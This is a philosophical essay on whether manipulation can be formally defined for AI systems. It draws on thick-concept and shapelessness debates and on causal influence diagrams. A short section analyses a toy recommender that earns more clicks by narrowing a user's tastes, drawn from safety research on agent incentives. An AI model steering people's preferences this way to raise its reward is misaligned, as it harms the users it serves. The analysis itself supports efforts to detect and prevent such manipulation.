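# Can manipulation be formally defined? Thick ethical concepts, causal definitions and learned classifiers

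## Thick concepts, extensions and causal models

Manipulation is a way of getting people to believe, want, feel or do something. Philosophers usually distinguish it from coercion, which works by force or threat, and from rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons, but they disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) roughly groups the proposed definitions into those based on bypassing reason, trickery, pressure and mixtures of these. It also describes a minority view that no definition will ever fit.

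Artificial intelligence has given the disagreement practical consequences. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a recommender system, the software that picks which videos or posts a person sees next, may collect more reward in training if it makes its users more predictable. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and Matija Franklin, Philip Tomei and Rebecca Gorman wrote *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) to specify what such phrases cover. A company that wants to obey the law, or just wants its chatbot to leave people's judgment intact, needs to work out which acts count as manipulation and express that in a form a machine can check, such as a quantity to reduce during training or a test to run on each draft reply.

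That work might be impossible. Manipulation may be a concept that both describes and evaluates, and some philosophers, following John McDowell, argue that the things such a concept applies to share no pattern that can be stated without evaluative words. If they are right, and manipulation is such a concept, then no formula built from causes, incentives and mental states will pick out exactly the manipulative acts. Assessing this argument requires some terms from philosophy and causal modelling.

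### Thick and thin

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985. Thick concepts, such as *cruel* and *selfish*, both evaluate and describe. Someone who calls an act wrong, using a thin concept, condemns it but leaves open nearly everything about what happened. Someone who calls it selfish also implies that the agent put her own interests ahead of other people's to some degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains. Thick concepts can also express praise. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Max calls Jane courageous, which both commends her and describes her as willing to face risk.

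Philosophers dispute almost everything about thick words except the examples. They disagree, for instance, about whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning or only something speakers usually convey by using it. The line between evaluative and descriptive words is also unclear. *Square*, *gold* and *recursive* are clearly descriptive, unlike *ought*, but *honest* might be a borderline case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

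This untidiness matters to anyone who wants to define manipulation without evaluative words, because many of the obvious ingredients may themselves be evaluative. In their survey of the field in *Online manipulation* (2022), Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk observe that defining manipulation as deceptive influence already includes a normative component, because the concept of deception has one. A programmer who adopts that definition still has to specify what counts as deception. If that depends on which omissions are unfair, the definition still relies on a moral judgment.

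### Sense, extension and counterexamples

The sense of a word is what a competent speaker grasps in understanding it. Its extension is the set of all actual and possible things to which it correctly applies. Terms with different senses can have the same extension. People used the word *water* competently for thousands of years before anyone had heard of hydrogen, and neither *water* nor *H2O* contains the other as part of its meaning, yet both terms apply to the same stuff. A difference in wording also need not mark a difference in the things described. In Philippa Foot's example, a speaker who refuses to say *prune* and insists on *dried plum* is still talking about prunes.

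This is encouraging for the designer, because a machine needs only a test that comes out positive for the acts to which *manipulation* applies, not the sense of the word. The test could be as foreign to ordinary speakers as a chemical formula. A formal definition therefore doesn't fail just because nobody means anything like it by the word.

The definition does need to be extensionally adequate, meaning that it must cover everything the concept applies to and nothing else. Philosophers test this by thinking of a real or imagined case and checking whether the proposed conditions agree with their own judgment about it. Jongepier and Klenk call this the method of cases.

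A definition is extensionally adequate if it covers all and only the things the term applies to, including cases nobody has looked at yet. Defining a bird as an animal that flies fails this test because it includes bats and excludes penguins, and either error would be enough to refute it. "An animal with feathers" classifies every living species correctly, but it also includes feathered dinosaurs that palaeontologists do not class as birds. A definition can therefore agree with every case considered so far and still be extensionally inadequate.

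Checking a definition against cases is less straightforward for manipulation than for bats. A counterexample depends on someone's judgment about the case, and Jongepier and Klenk ask whose judgment that is, given that the intuitions in the literature come largely from philosophers in rich Western societies. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Shlomo Cohen goes through the leading definitions and finds cases that each gets wrong, but he does not call the result a refutation. He says that social concepts are a little vague and that demanding strict necessary and sufficient conditions may be asking too much. That seems fair for borderline cases, but it does not excuse a definition that gets a case wrong when nearly everybody is sure of the answer.

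According to the widely accepted principle of supervenience, two cases cannot differ evaluatively unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. This limits how irregular the extension of an evaluative concept can be. If one father's remark to his son was cruel and another father's was not, the cases must also differ in some other way, perhaps in the tone, what the son had lost that week, or how much the father knew about it. A full enough non-evaluative description of a case therefore settles whether the remark was cruel.

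Supervenience means that the non-evaluative facts about an act fix whether it is cruel. Complete non-evaluative descriptions of every possible cruel act, joined with "or", would therefore cover all and only the cruel acts. A designer could not use this as a definition, because the list would be endless and compiling it would require judging, case by case, which acts are cruel. Supervenience does not guarantee that cruel acts share a pattern, describable in non-evaluative terms, that would let someone who had seen a thousand of them recognise the next, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

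### What a formal account might be for

"Formalizing manipulation" can refer to quite different projects, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat another. Let *M* be the set of manipulative acts and *D* the set of acts that satisfy some formal condition.

A definition is the most demanding aim because it requires *D* and *M* to be the same set, so one clear case that is in only one of them is enough to refute it.

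A designer may settle for a sufficient safeguard, meaning a condition broad enough that *M* lies wholly inside *D*. A system that avoids everything in *D* avoids manipulation, along with many harmless acts. For example, a customer-service program that could send only factual answers vetted in advance by its owners would have few opportunities to manipulate anybody, but it also couldn't console an upset customer. Ruling out harmless acts is a drawback, but a safeguard fails only if it lets a manipulative act through. Even the vetted answers may not prevent all manipulation, since choosing which true facts to present can be manipulative too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing advertising. A ban on all output would prevent it entirely, so the more useful way to judge a safeguard is by how much useful behaviour it gives up.

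The loosest aim is a rough measure, a number that tends to be higher where there is more manipulation. A company could use such a number to judge which of two versions of a model is worse. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good proxy because more hidden influence means more manipulation on average, though it says the proxy backfires in some cases. It might do so for nagging and guilt trips, which are overt but which people commonly count as manipulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also accepts an inexact definition. He doubts that a precise one can capture the everyday concept, but he thinks an approximate one will do for the legal right he proposes against certain forms of manipulation.

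The claim that thick concepts are shapeless, meaning that they have no uniting descriptive pattern, challenges attempts to define manipulation but does not rule out safeguards against it. A simple rule can cover every manipulative act even if those acts share no descriptive pattern, although the less regular they are, the more harmless behaviour the rule is likely to cover too. A rough measure can also be useful, since it can be wrong about many single cases and still be right on average. Shapelessness becomes a problem when someone presents a safeguard or a measure as a definition of manipulation.

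### Causal influence diagrams

The formal proposals that look most promising as non-evaluative definitions come from causal modelling. A causal graph represents a situation as a set of variables with arrows between them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and a directed path is a chain of arrows that all point in the same direction. Each variable's value is given by a function of the variables with arrows into it, plus some element of chance.

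Unlike a table of correlations, such a graph can represent interventions. An intervention on a variable *X*, written do(*X* = *x*), sets *X* to a chosen value and overrides whatever normally determines it, while the rest of the model works as before. Suppose that people with narrow tastes click on more videos. This does not show that narrowing someone's tastes would produce more clicks, because boredom might cause both. Intervening on tastes while leaving boredom unchanged distinguishes the two explanations.

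A causal influence diagram adds an agent to a causal model. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a version from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, in which some nodes are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the agent is trained to maximize), and the rest are ordinary features of the world. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it acts. A policy is a rule that maps those observations to an action, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total utility.

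Their recurring concern is a recommender that shifts its users' preferences, and a toy version with invented numbers illustrates the analysis. The user starts with broad tastes. On day one the system shows the user either a varied feed, which leaves those tastes broad, or a narrow feed, which narrows them overnight. People with narrow tastes are easy to please. The utility is the number of clicks over two days.

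| Feed on day one | Clicks on day one | Tastes on day two | Clicks on day two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 6 | Broad | 5 | 11 |
| Narrow | 5 | Narrow | 9 | 14 |

The diagram has arrows from the feed to the clicks, from the feed to the tastes, and from the tastes to the clicks. The optimal policy is the narrow feed, although the user likes it less given her tastes on day one.

An instrumental control incentive is an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises its reward. The formal definition compares two expected utilities. Let *A* be the decision, *U* the total utility and *X* the variable in question. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy π\*, some alternative action *a* gives

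$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_a} \mid \mathrm{pa}^A\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}^A\,]$$

Here pa^*A*^ stands for what the agent observes before acting, and *U* with the subscript *X*~*a*~ is the utility that would result if the agent acted as it actually does but *X* took the value it would have had under *a*. In the toy case, if the user got the narrow feed but had the tastes that the varied feed would have left her with, she would click five times on each day, for a total of 10 instead of 14. The totals differ, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on her tastes. With her tastes held broad, the varied feed would get 11 clicks and the narrow feed 10, so the narrow feed's whole advantage comes from changing her tastes.

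The graph is informative even when nobody knows the numbers, which is often the case. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility. "Admits" means that some set of numbers would create the incentive, though the actual numbers may not. The test is attractive to designers because there can be no such incentive without a path. Farquhar and colleagues use it to build training objectives that leave out paths through what they call delicate parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs.

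*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* stresses that having an incentive is also different from acting on it. A recommender might be rewarded for narrowing people's tastes but never find a way to do it. However, the incentive analysis does not depend on what goes on inside the machine. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for the intention behind an AI system's influence, including its designers, the product, the user and the foreseeable effects, and describes the matter as unresolved. Farquhar and colleagues count an agent as intentionally influencing a variable if it has an incentive over that variable and does influence it.

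This apparatus contains variables, arrows, probabilities and expected totals, but no evaluative terms such as "fair" or "respectful". According to the shapelessness argument, if manipulation is a thick concept, no definition of it in these terms can be extensionally adequate.

### Four test cases

In each of the following four cases, someone influences another person's state of mind to get something he wants. The causal influence diagram for each case has a directed path from the influencer's action, through the other person's thoughts or feelings, to the influencer's goal.

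*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes how Iago sets out to ruin his general in Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago hints that Othello's wife Desdemona is having an affair with the officer Cassio, which he knows is false, and lets a misplaced handkerchief pass for proof. He then works on Othello's jealousy until Othello kills her. This is an undisputed case of manipulation, so an adequate definition has to cover it.

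An applicant wears a suit to a job interview so that the panel will think well of him. He is not giving them an argument, and the suit is poor evidence of what he is usually like. But the panel expects it, and Cohen remarks that wearing just anything could be disrespectful.

Jongepier and Klenk retell a case from the philosopher Allen Wood in which a politician silences a heckler by skilful manipulation, and we might applaud him for it. For example, the politician might be interrupted at a rally and, instead of having security remove the heckler, needle him in a good-humoured tone until he loses his temper and discredits himself in front of the crowd.

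A doctor who thinks her patient should have an operation tells him that 90% of patients survive it. She could have said that 10% die, which is the same fact, but there is some evidence that patients agree more readily when they hear the survival rate. She has to put the figure one way or the other, and even if she gives both, one must come first. Some defenders of such "nudges" conclude that choosing the frame deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a packed subway train. Everyone on the train is bound to bump into someone, but he uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

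## The case that no descriptive pattern unites a thick concept

Each of the four test cases contains the same kind of causal path, so the path alone cannot separate Iago's hints from the applicant's suit. The shapelessness argument, which goes back to John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), is a reason to doubt that any non-evaluative description will separate them, even one that includes what the influencer knew and what the other person would otherwise have thought.

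### What supervenience leaves open

McDowell was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who, as he read them, thought that people project values onto a world that contains none. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, explains that this view commits them to splitting every value judgment into two parts. Someone who calls an act brave first detects a feature that the act has regardless of what anyone thinks of it, and then takes an attitude towards things with that feature. McDowell called this separation "disentangling", and it requires every value term to have a non-evaluative counterpart that applies to exactly the same things.

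McDowell pointed out that supervenience does not guarantee that a thick concept has a non-evaluative counterpart, because the non-evaluative difference between a brave act and one that is not brave can vary from case to case. One pair of acts might differ in how dangerous they were, and another in what the agent was trying to protect. Someone could describe thousands of brave acts in non-evaluative terms and still find nothing, in those terms, that groups just those acts together.

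Simon Blackburn introduced the word "shapeless" for such concepts in his reply to McDowell. Roberts explains a concept's shape as whatever unites the things that fall under it. Brave acts have an evaluative shape, since they are all brave, but they have no non-evaluative shape if nothing else unites them. Inventing a word for the missing feature might not help if, as McDowell thought possible, people could learn the new word only by first mastering "brave".

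### The outsider

So far this is only a possibility. To make it credible, McDowell described a thought experiment about an observer. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, calls this observer Theo, for "the external observer".

Theo watches a close-knit community apply its own term for some virtue. He can record any non-evaluative fact about each case. He doesn't share the members' admiration for the virtue or try to understand what they see in it. After a while, they show him new cases and ask whether the term applies.

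If disentangling is possible for this term, Theo should be able to answer. The members would be responding to a feature that exists independently of their admiration, so he shouldn't need to understand the admiration to find it. McDowell thought it implausible that an observer like Theo could always succeed. If Theo fails, one natural explanation is that there is no such feature.

No human being ever meets the conditions placed on Theo. Bernard Williams thought that an insightful observer could anticipate how people will use a term without sharing their values, but only by grasping its evaluative point in imagination. Real anthropologists do this, but Theo is not allowed to. In *Thick Evaluation*, Kirchin (2017) says that an observer who draws on her own evaluative concepts to understand the community is turning herself into an insider, so her success would prove nothing.

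Blomberg reconstructs the argument as an attack on non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes rather than beliefs. It has four premises:

1. People apply some moral concepts genuinely, which means that they follow a consistent standard and are not just voicing feelings.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, a genuine application of a concept picks out a natural kind, meaning a kind that could figure in a scientific account of the world.
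3. If a concept picks out a natural kind, Theo could in principle learn its extension.
4. There is at least one genuine moral concept whose extension Theo could not learn, even in principle.

The last two premises imply that at least one genuine moral concept picks out no natural kind. Together with the first two, they imply that non-cognitivism is false. A designer who wants to define manipulation can stay neutral about non-cognitivism, because the last two premises threaten a definition on their own.

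Blomberg objects that the fourth premise rests on a contestable intuition. Hare had the opposite intuition. He imagined a hard-bitten person who can recognise the qualities that people call kind but does not esteem them, and he thought this person could easily predict whom others would call kind next. Blomberg replies that Hare has assumed what he needed to show, which is that those qualities are purely descriptive. Blomberg concludes that the two sides are at a stand-off, with each side's arguments convincing only people who already agree.

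He does place the burden of proof on Hare, since Hare has to claim that every thick concept has a descriptive pattern, while McDowell needs only one that lacks it. This is fair in a dispute about non-cognitivism, but it does little to settle whether manipulation can be defined, because manipulation might have a pattern even if some other moral concept has none. Blackburn, for instance, accepted that "funny" and "gross" are shapeless, but according to Blomberg he thought that "cruel" and "courageous" do have a descriptive shape.

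Theo's failure would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the pattern might be too intricate for anyone to notice without making evaluations. A definition would then exist, although nobody could find it by his method.

### How added facts reverse a verdict

Defenders of shapelessness mostly rely on examples. Kirchin argues that defining kindness as concern for others is too loose if the phrase is read without any evaluation, because concern for others in that sense also plays a part in brave acts and even in cruel torture. Listing types of act doesn't help either, because telling the truth and telling a white lie can both be kind.

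He then describes a young child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it with her might be cruel, but it can be kind if the adult refuses because the chocolate may rot her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, it might be kinder to share despite that risk. It might even be kind to give extra chocolate to her alone, though this would be unfair to the other children, if nothing else will stop her tears and one treat won't start a bad habit. Kirchin thinks a further fact can always change the verdict again.

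Cruelty is similar. For example, a man tells his brother that the brother's novel is no good. The remark is cruel if the brother has just lost his wife and the book is all that gets him out of bed. It may be kind if the brother is about to quit his job to live off the book. It is also cruel if the man saves it for a dinner party so that the brother's friends will hear.

An outsider could try to follow how insiders use "kind" by listing the features of acts they call kind. From the cases she has seen, she might conclude that an act is kind if it has features *a*, *b* and *c*, or *b*, *c* and *d*, or *e*, *f* and *g*. Then she meets an act with *a*, *b* and *c* that also has a new feature *x*, and the insiders call it cruel. She can add an exception for *x*, but the next case may need another. Kirchin calls this "outrunning", meaning that descriptions drawn from earlier cases keep failing to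 capture how the concept applies to new ones.

Other thick concepts raise the same problem. Roberts points out that leaving a conversation without drawing attention to oneself can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is often impolite, but it may be tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder.

Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, tests the idea that courage is strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who resolutely slaps every crying baby in a hospital room so that he can read in peace fits this description but is not courageous. Someone might add that the determination must be appropriate. Croom replies that deciding what is appropriate requires an evaluative outlook, so the revised definition is no longer purely descriptive.

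Defenders of shapelessness usually assume that it holds at every level of non-evaluative description. Kirchin asks whether the description may include the agent's intentions, or only the movements of limbs or even subatomic particles. He notes that people rarely discuss whether this choice matters. It could matter a good deal for manipulation, because a list of words and gestures would almost certainly fail to capture the concept, but causal definitions can use beliefs, goals and incentives.

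### Holism and uncodifiability

In these examples, a fact that supports a verdict in one case can count against it, or not count at all, in another. Holism about reasons is the general claim that reasons behave like this, and Jonathan Dancy is its best-known defender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a remark's humour, which is often a reason to make the remark. The humour may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and an especially strong one if the mood is unduly sombre.

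Holism is the main argument for moral particularism, which in its boldest form denies that there are any moral principles. These bold particularists think morality cannot be codified, meaning that no set of principles captures which non-moral facts make acts right or wrong. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, shows how this leads to shapelessness. Suppose that all right acts, and only those, shared some natural property, such as maximising happiness. The principle "maximising happiness is right" would then codify morality. Anyone who denies that morality can be codified must therefore deny that right acts share such a property.

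Roberts draws the connection in the other direction. If tact has no non-evaluative shape, there is no useful general rule about what an act must be like to be tactful, and a feature that makes one act tactful may make another tactless. She adds that two acts could then share all their own non-evaluative features and still differ in tact because of their surroundings. She thinks a description that guaranteed the same verdict on both might have to include the whole world around each act.

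The argument from holism has a gap, because reasons might change with context in a regular way that principles can describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this reply and illustrates it with Kant, who arguably combined holism with a rule. On this reading, advancing someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, and otherwise counts for nothing.

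The chocolate example has the same weakness. A rule that weighed the harm to the child's teeth against the comfort she would get could reproduce the first few verdicts. The example is only a few steps long, so it cannot settle the dispute over whether anyone could complete such a rule without using words like "trivial" or "unfair".

Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principle that fit all the cases would be a "cosmic accident". His opponents answer that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness were the same thing as non-malicious pleasure, pleasure would count in favour of some things and not others, and the principle would be no accident. Margaret Little and Mark Lance take a middle position, accepting moral generalisations that hold only in normal or privileged conditions. On their view, lying is wrong, but not in a game where deception is part of the fun. People can reason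 with such generalisations, but a programmer would still have to specify which conditions are normal.

### Meaning and extension

Shapelessness has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the meaning of an evaluative term does not contain a non-evaluative pattern that unites its instances. On the strong reading, no such pattern exists at all. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that only the strong reading has the consequences that philosophers usually draw from shapelessness.

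The crudest form of hedonism illustrates the difference between weak and strong shapelessness. Suppose all and only pleasant things turned out to be good in themselves. This would be a discovery about goodness that a competent speaker couldn't have worked out from the meaning of "good". Weak shapelessness would then be true of the word, and strong shapelessness would be false. A designer could use "pleasant" as an extensionally adequate definition of "good in itself", just as "H2O" can be used to define water. Only strong shapelessness rules out such a definition.

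McDowell's wording leaves unclear which reading he meant. He wrote that understanding why certain things belong together may require understanding the evaluative term. If understanding a term means grasping its sense, this is the weak reading, which Väyrynen thinks is perhaps the more natural way to take McDowell's reasoning. But Blackburn, one of McDowell's opponents, could accept the weak reading. He held that the meanings of moral words don't fix which acts they apply to, and that bad people "moralize badly, but need not be confused".

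McDowell also appealed to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil has learned to add two each time and continues the series correctly up to 1,000. He then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Pointing to the earlier numbers will not prove him wrong, since they fit his rule as well. McDowell concluded that people can use a word consistently without an independent feature of the world to guide them. In his view, people who think a value term must have a non-evaluative counterpart are looking for a guarantee of consistency that is not available.

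Alexander Miller and Gerald Lang accuse McDowell of conflating the two readings. Väyrynen reports that Miller thinks the rule-following considerations may show that nobody can find a non-evaluative shape for a value term just by reflecting on concepts. That supports weak shapelessness, but moral or scientific inquiry might still discover a shape. Lang objects, and Blomberg agrees, that the considerations undermine the third premise of the outsider argument. If past use never settles future use, Theo might fail to predict the next case even when the community's term does pick out a natural kind, so his failure would not be evidence that the kind is missing. The considerations also apply to language in general, so they give no special reason to doubt that value terms have a non-evaluative shape. Croom thinks these critics have misunderstood McDowell.

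Tsu draws another argument from Wittgenstein. Tennis, baseball and board games are all games, but Wittgenstein thought that they share no single feature. One game resembles a second in one way, and the second resembles a third in another. If moral concepts work like this, right acts need not have anything in common except being right. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that overlapping similarities are still a pattern, even if it has the form "this feature or that one or the other". They add that without some pattern, nobody could learn the concept from a finite number of examples.

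Väyrynen finds no direct argument for strong shapelessness in the literature. Even if the patterns are too complex to put into words, strong shapelessness does not follow, because a pattern that nobody can express is still a pattern. Nor does it follow from the view that goodness is a different property from every natural one, since someone who holds that view could still think that all and only good things increase utility. Väyrynen also argues that many non-evaluative words, like value words, cannot be fully captured by descriptions.

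### Taking a thick concept apart

The outsider also appears in a narrower argument, which Williams, Hilary Putnam and others used against analyses that divide a thick concept into a descriptive part and a thin evaluation. Roberts thinks that philosophers have confused this argument with McDowell's. On the simplest two-part analysis, an act is tactful if and only if it has certain non-evaluative features, *T*, and is good because it has them. They argued that this must be wrong because it implies that an outsider could learn to apply "tactful" just by looking for *T*, which is implausible.

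Roberts replies that this defeats only Hare's version, in which *T* by itself picks out exactly the tactful acts, and that other versions avoid the problem. In one, roughly Blackburn's, the goodness of *T* depends on context in a way that no rule can capture. In another, based on work by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, a tactful act has some good-making features of a general sort, such as having to do with concern for people's feelings, but the exact features are left unspecified. Roberts contrasts these versions with the view that tact is irreducibly thick, meaning it has no separable parts.

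| View | Does "tactful" divide into parts? | Does a non-evaluative pattern cover exactly the tactful acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | Yes | Yes, and it is part of the meaning |
| Roughly Blackburn's | Yes | No |
| Elstein and Hurka | Yes | Yes, but the meaning does not specify it |
| Irreducible thickness | No | No |

Whether an extensionally adequate definition is possible depends on the last column, which does not follow from the middle column. A concept can divide into description and evaluation and still be shapeless. On Elstein and Hurka's view, tact is shapeless in the weak sense but not in the strong one, so a definition exists even though speakers could not produce it by reflecting on what they mean.

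McDowell's claim was also much broader than the argument about two-part analyses. He never distinguished thick from thin concepts, and Roberts reads him as making a point about evaluation in general. If McDowell was right, "good" and "wrong" are as shapeless as "tactful", although they have no descriptive part to separate out, so shapelessness cannot be what makes a concept irreducibly thick. Roberts says that anyone who believes in irreducible thickness must also claim that calling an act tactful is itself an evaluation, not a way of calling it good.

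This view still allows approximate descriptions. Its defenders can agree that tact usually has something to do with concern for other people's feelings, while denying that this description fits every case of tact and nothing else.

### How much the examples can prove

Kirchin is sympathetic to shapelessness, but he thinks its defenders have claimed too much. If there were only finitely many ways for an act to be kind, even 20,005 of them, someone could in principle list them all. Outrunning therefore has to mean that there are infinitely many ways of being kind. Infinitely many kind acts would not be enough, because they might all be kind in one of a few ways.

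He can find nothing to support this except the chocolate example and others like it. People expect the verdicts to keep reversing forever only if they already doubt that a description could capture kindness, so using the example as proof begs the question. Kirchin thinks the weaker claim that shapelessness is merely likely is no better, because the evidence is the same. Someone with the opposite hunch could point out that science has often found a simple order beneath things that looked hopelessly varied.

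Kirchin himself concludes that the evaluative could be shapeless, and that we will probably never be able to establish whether it is. An outsider whose list of descriptive features has worked so far can't tell whether the next case will fit it, and even if she had found the correct pattern, she wouldn't know it. Most people don't feel this uncertainty about kindness. They apply the word to new cases with some confidence, and they are seldom baffled when a further fact changes the verdict. Kirchin takes this as modest support for the idea that they are recognising kindness itself rather than a hidden descriptive pattern.

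He admits that this argument is not conclusive, since people might be following a descriptive pattern that they cannot articulate. That reply seems strong, because native speakers can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, often without being able to state the rule it breaks, so this kind of confidence is compatible with an underlying pattern. Roberts says that neither side has a conclusive argument. Väyrynen accepts that, for all he knows, strong shapelessness may be true, but adds that it may also be false.

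## Two replies: learners need patterns, and non-evaluative words behave the same way

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think that value terms must have a descriptive pattern, because otherwise nobody could learn them. Väyrynen is willing to suppose that descriptions cannot fully capture value terms, but he argues that the same is true of many non-evaluative words. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, someone who wants to define manipulation at least has a pattern to look for. Väyrynen's reply is less encouraging for her, because a word can be hard to define for reasons that have nothing to do with value.

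### Learning from finitely many examples

Jackson, Pettit and Smith made their case in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). In *Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, López de Sa (2008) lays out their argument in steps, starting from supervenience, which by itself would allow the right acts to be a random assortment.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this can't be so, because people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to acts they have never come across. They conclude that the right acts share a commonality, by which they mean whatever lets a learner project from the examples to new cases. A pattern that nobody could know would not be enough, because a connection that looks random to every learner is as hard to learn as one that really is random.

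An opponent could accept this and say that people can state the pattern only in evaluative terms. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that this is just G. E. Moore's old doctrine that moral properties are in a class of their own, and they accuse particularists who retreat to it of "false advertising". The charge may embarrass particularists, but it doesn't show that the doctrine is false. If the doctrine is true, a designer should worry, because she cannot build a causal model out of words like "unfair".

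The commonality they have in mind can be a disjunction. Suppose there are only four games. The first two share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. No feature belongs to all four, but each game has F1 or F2 or F3. Tsu distinguishes this from the trivial disjunction "is the first game, or the second, or the third, or the fourth", which nobody would deny but which doesn't help us decide whether a fifth activity is a game. We can at least check whether a fifth activity has F1, F2 or F3. However, the disjunction must also exclude non-games. If F1 is having a winner, the disjunction wrongly counts elections and lawsuits as games.

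Tsu doubts that learning requires any such commonality. He borrows one objection from Jay Garfield, who argued that human minds are limited, so people could learn a commonality only if it were short and clear. Yet hardly anyone has produced a convincing one even for "game". If the answer is that learners recognize something they cannot put into words, Tsu thinks Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how learners do this.

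People can follow a pattern that they cannot state, as native speakers' grasp of grammar suggests. The pattern must be simple enough for a person to learn, but it needn't be simple enough to state in a sentence. Garfield's point is still a fair warning against taking learnability as a sign that a definition can be written.

Tsu also appeals to prototypes. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they do penguins. On her theory, most concepts have no non-trivial feature that all their members share, and people learn the features of typical members instead. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests something similar. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, and takes it back on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Understanding "bird" would then mean knowing such defaults and what overrides them.

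These theories are a weaker objection than Tsu thinks. Someone could apply the rule "close enough to a robin, in these respects and with these weights" to a new animal, so the rule seems to count as a commonality in the loose sense of whatever allows projection. Whether defaults also provide a commonality depends on the list of defeating conditions. If the list is finite, the concept has a pattern with exceptions, but if it never ends, no description can fully capture the concept.

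Prototypes do weaken the inference from competence to a pattern that covers the whole extension. Someone who has learned only what typical kindness is like might agree with everybody about ordinary cases and have no reliable view about strange ones. Her competence would be evidence only of a pattern among the ordinary cases, but an extensionally adequate definition has to get the strange ones right too.

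### Because of how things are

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue separately from what they regard as a platitude, that predicates apply because of how things are. For example, people who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural has to explain why he doesn't oppose spectacles. If right acts shared no descriptive pattern, they argue, it would be incredible that people apply "right" so consistently to those acts and to no others.

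Tsu replies with the example of jade. People consistently use that name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. He also mentions "grue", an invented word for things that look green if examined up to today and blue if examined later. A person could follow the rule for "grue" consistently even though the colours it covers are completely different.

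Jade is an awkward example for Tsu's purposes because "jadeite or nephrite" is an excellent definition, even if the disjunction may be, as he says, too trivial to interest a moral theorist. A customs officer with the right instruments could use it to sort jade from everything else without any appreciation of jewellery. If manipulation turned out to be two or three causal structures under one name, a designer would likewise have a usable definition.

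Tsu makes a stronger point when he asks how Jackson, Pettit and Smith measure similarity. Jadeite and nephrite are alike by one measure and unlike by another, so the claim that a word should apply to similar things is empty until someone specifies which similarities count. The platitude also seems compatible with shapelessness if "because" can refer to a different feature in each case. One act can be cruel because of what the victim had just lost, and another because of who was listening, even if the two acts share no feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides agree that the generalisations that supervenience guarantees are not moral principles, since they are massively disjunctive, may be full of irrelevant information and explain nothing.

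### Counting the ways to sort cases

A calculation illustrates how little those generalisations provide. Suppose that ten yes-or-no features settle whether a remark is cruel, such as whether it is true, whether other people can hear it and whether the hearer has just lost someone. There are 2^10^, or 1,024, combinations. A remark with a given combination is either cruel or not, so there are 2^1024^ ways of sorting the combinations into cruel and not cruel, a number with 309 digits.

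Supervenience on those ten features guarantees that one of the sortings is correct, but that sorting might be no better than a list of verdicts when written out. A sorting recorded as a row of yeses and noes takes up 1,024 bits. There are fewer than 2^1001^ different files of 1,000 bits or less, so under any coding scheme, fewer than one sorting in eight million can be stored in a file that short.

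Examples alone also can't teach a learner how to judge new cases. After she has heard the verdicts on 1,000 of the 1,024 combinations, nearly 17 million ways of sorting all of them into cruel and not cruel still fit those verdicts. Any combination she hasn't heard about is cruel in exactly half of these sortings.

She does much better if she can assume that the rule is simple. Suppose she knows that a remark is cruel exactly when three of the ten features each take a particular value, but not which features or which values. Only 960 rules have this form, and sixty cases chosen at random would eliminate all but the right one at least 98% of the time.

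People do learn value terms, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith can fairly say that some learners can learn the correct sorting. But a learner can also succeed if she has few candidates to choose from, however complicated each of them is. Suppose people were born with a thousand candidate sortings, each as irregular as a series of coin tosses. Each example would eliminate about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and twenty examples would single out the right one more than 99.9% of the time. Children would then sort new cases with confidence, even though an outsider born without the candidates would have no short rule to find.

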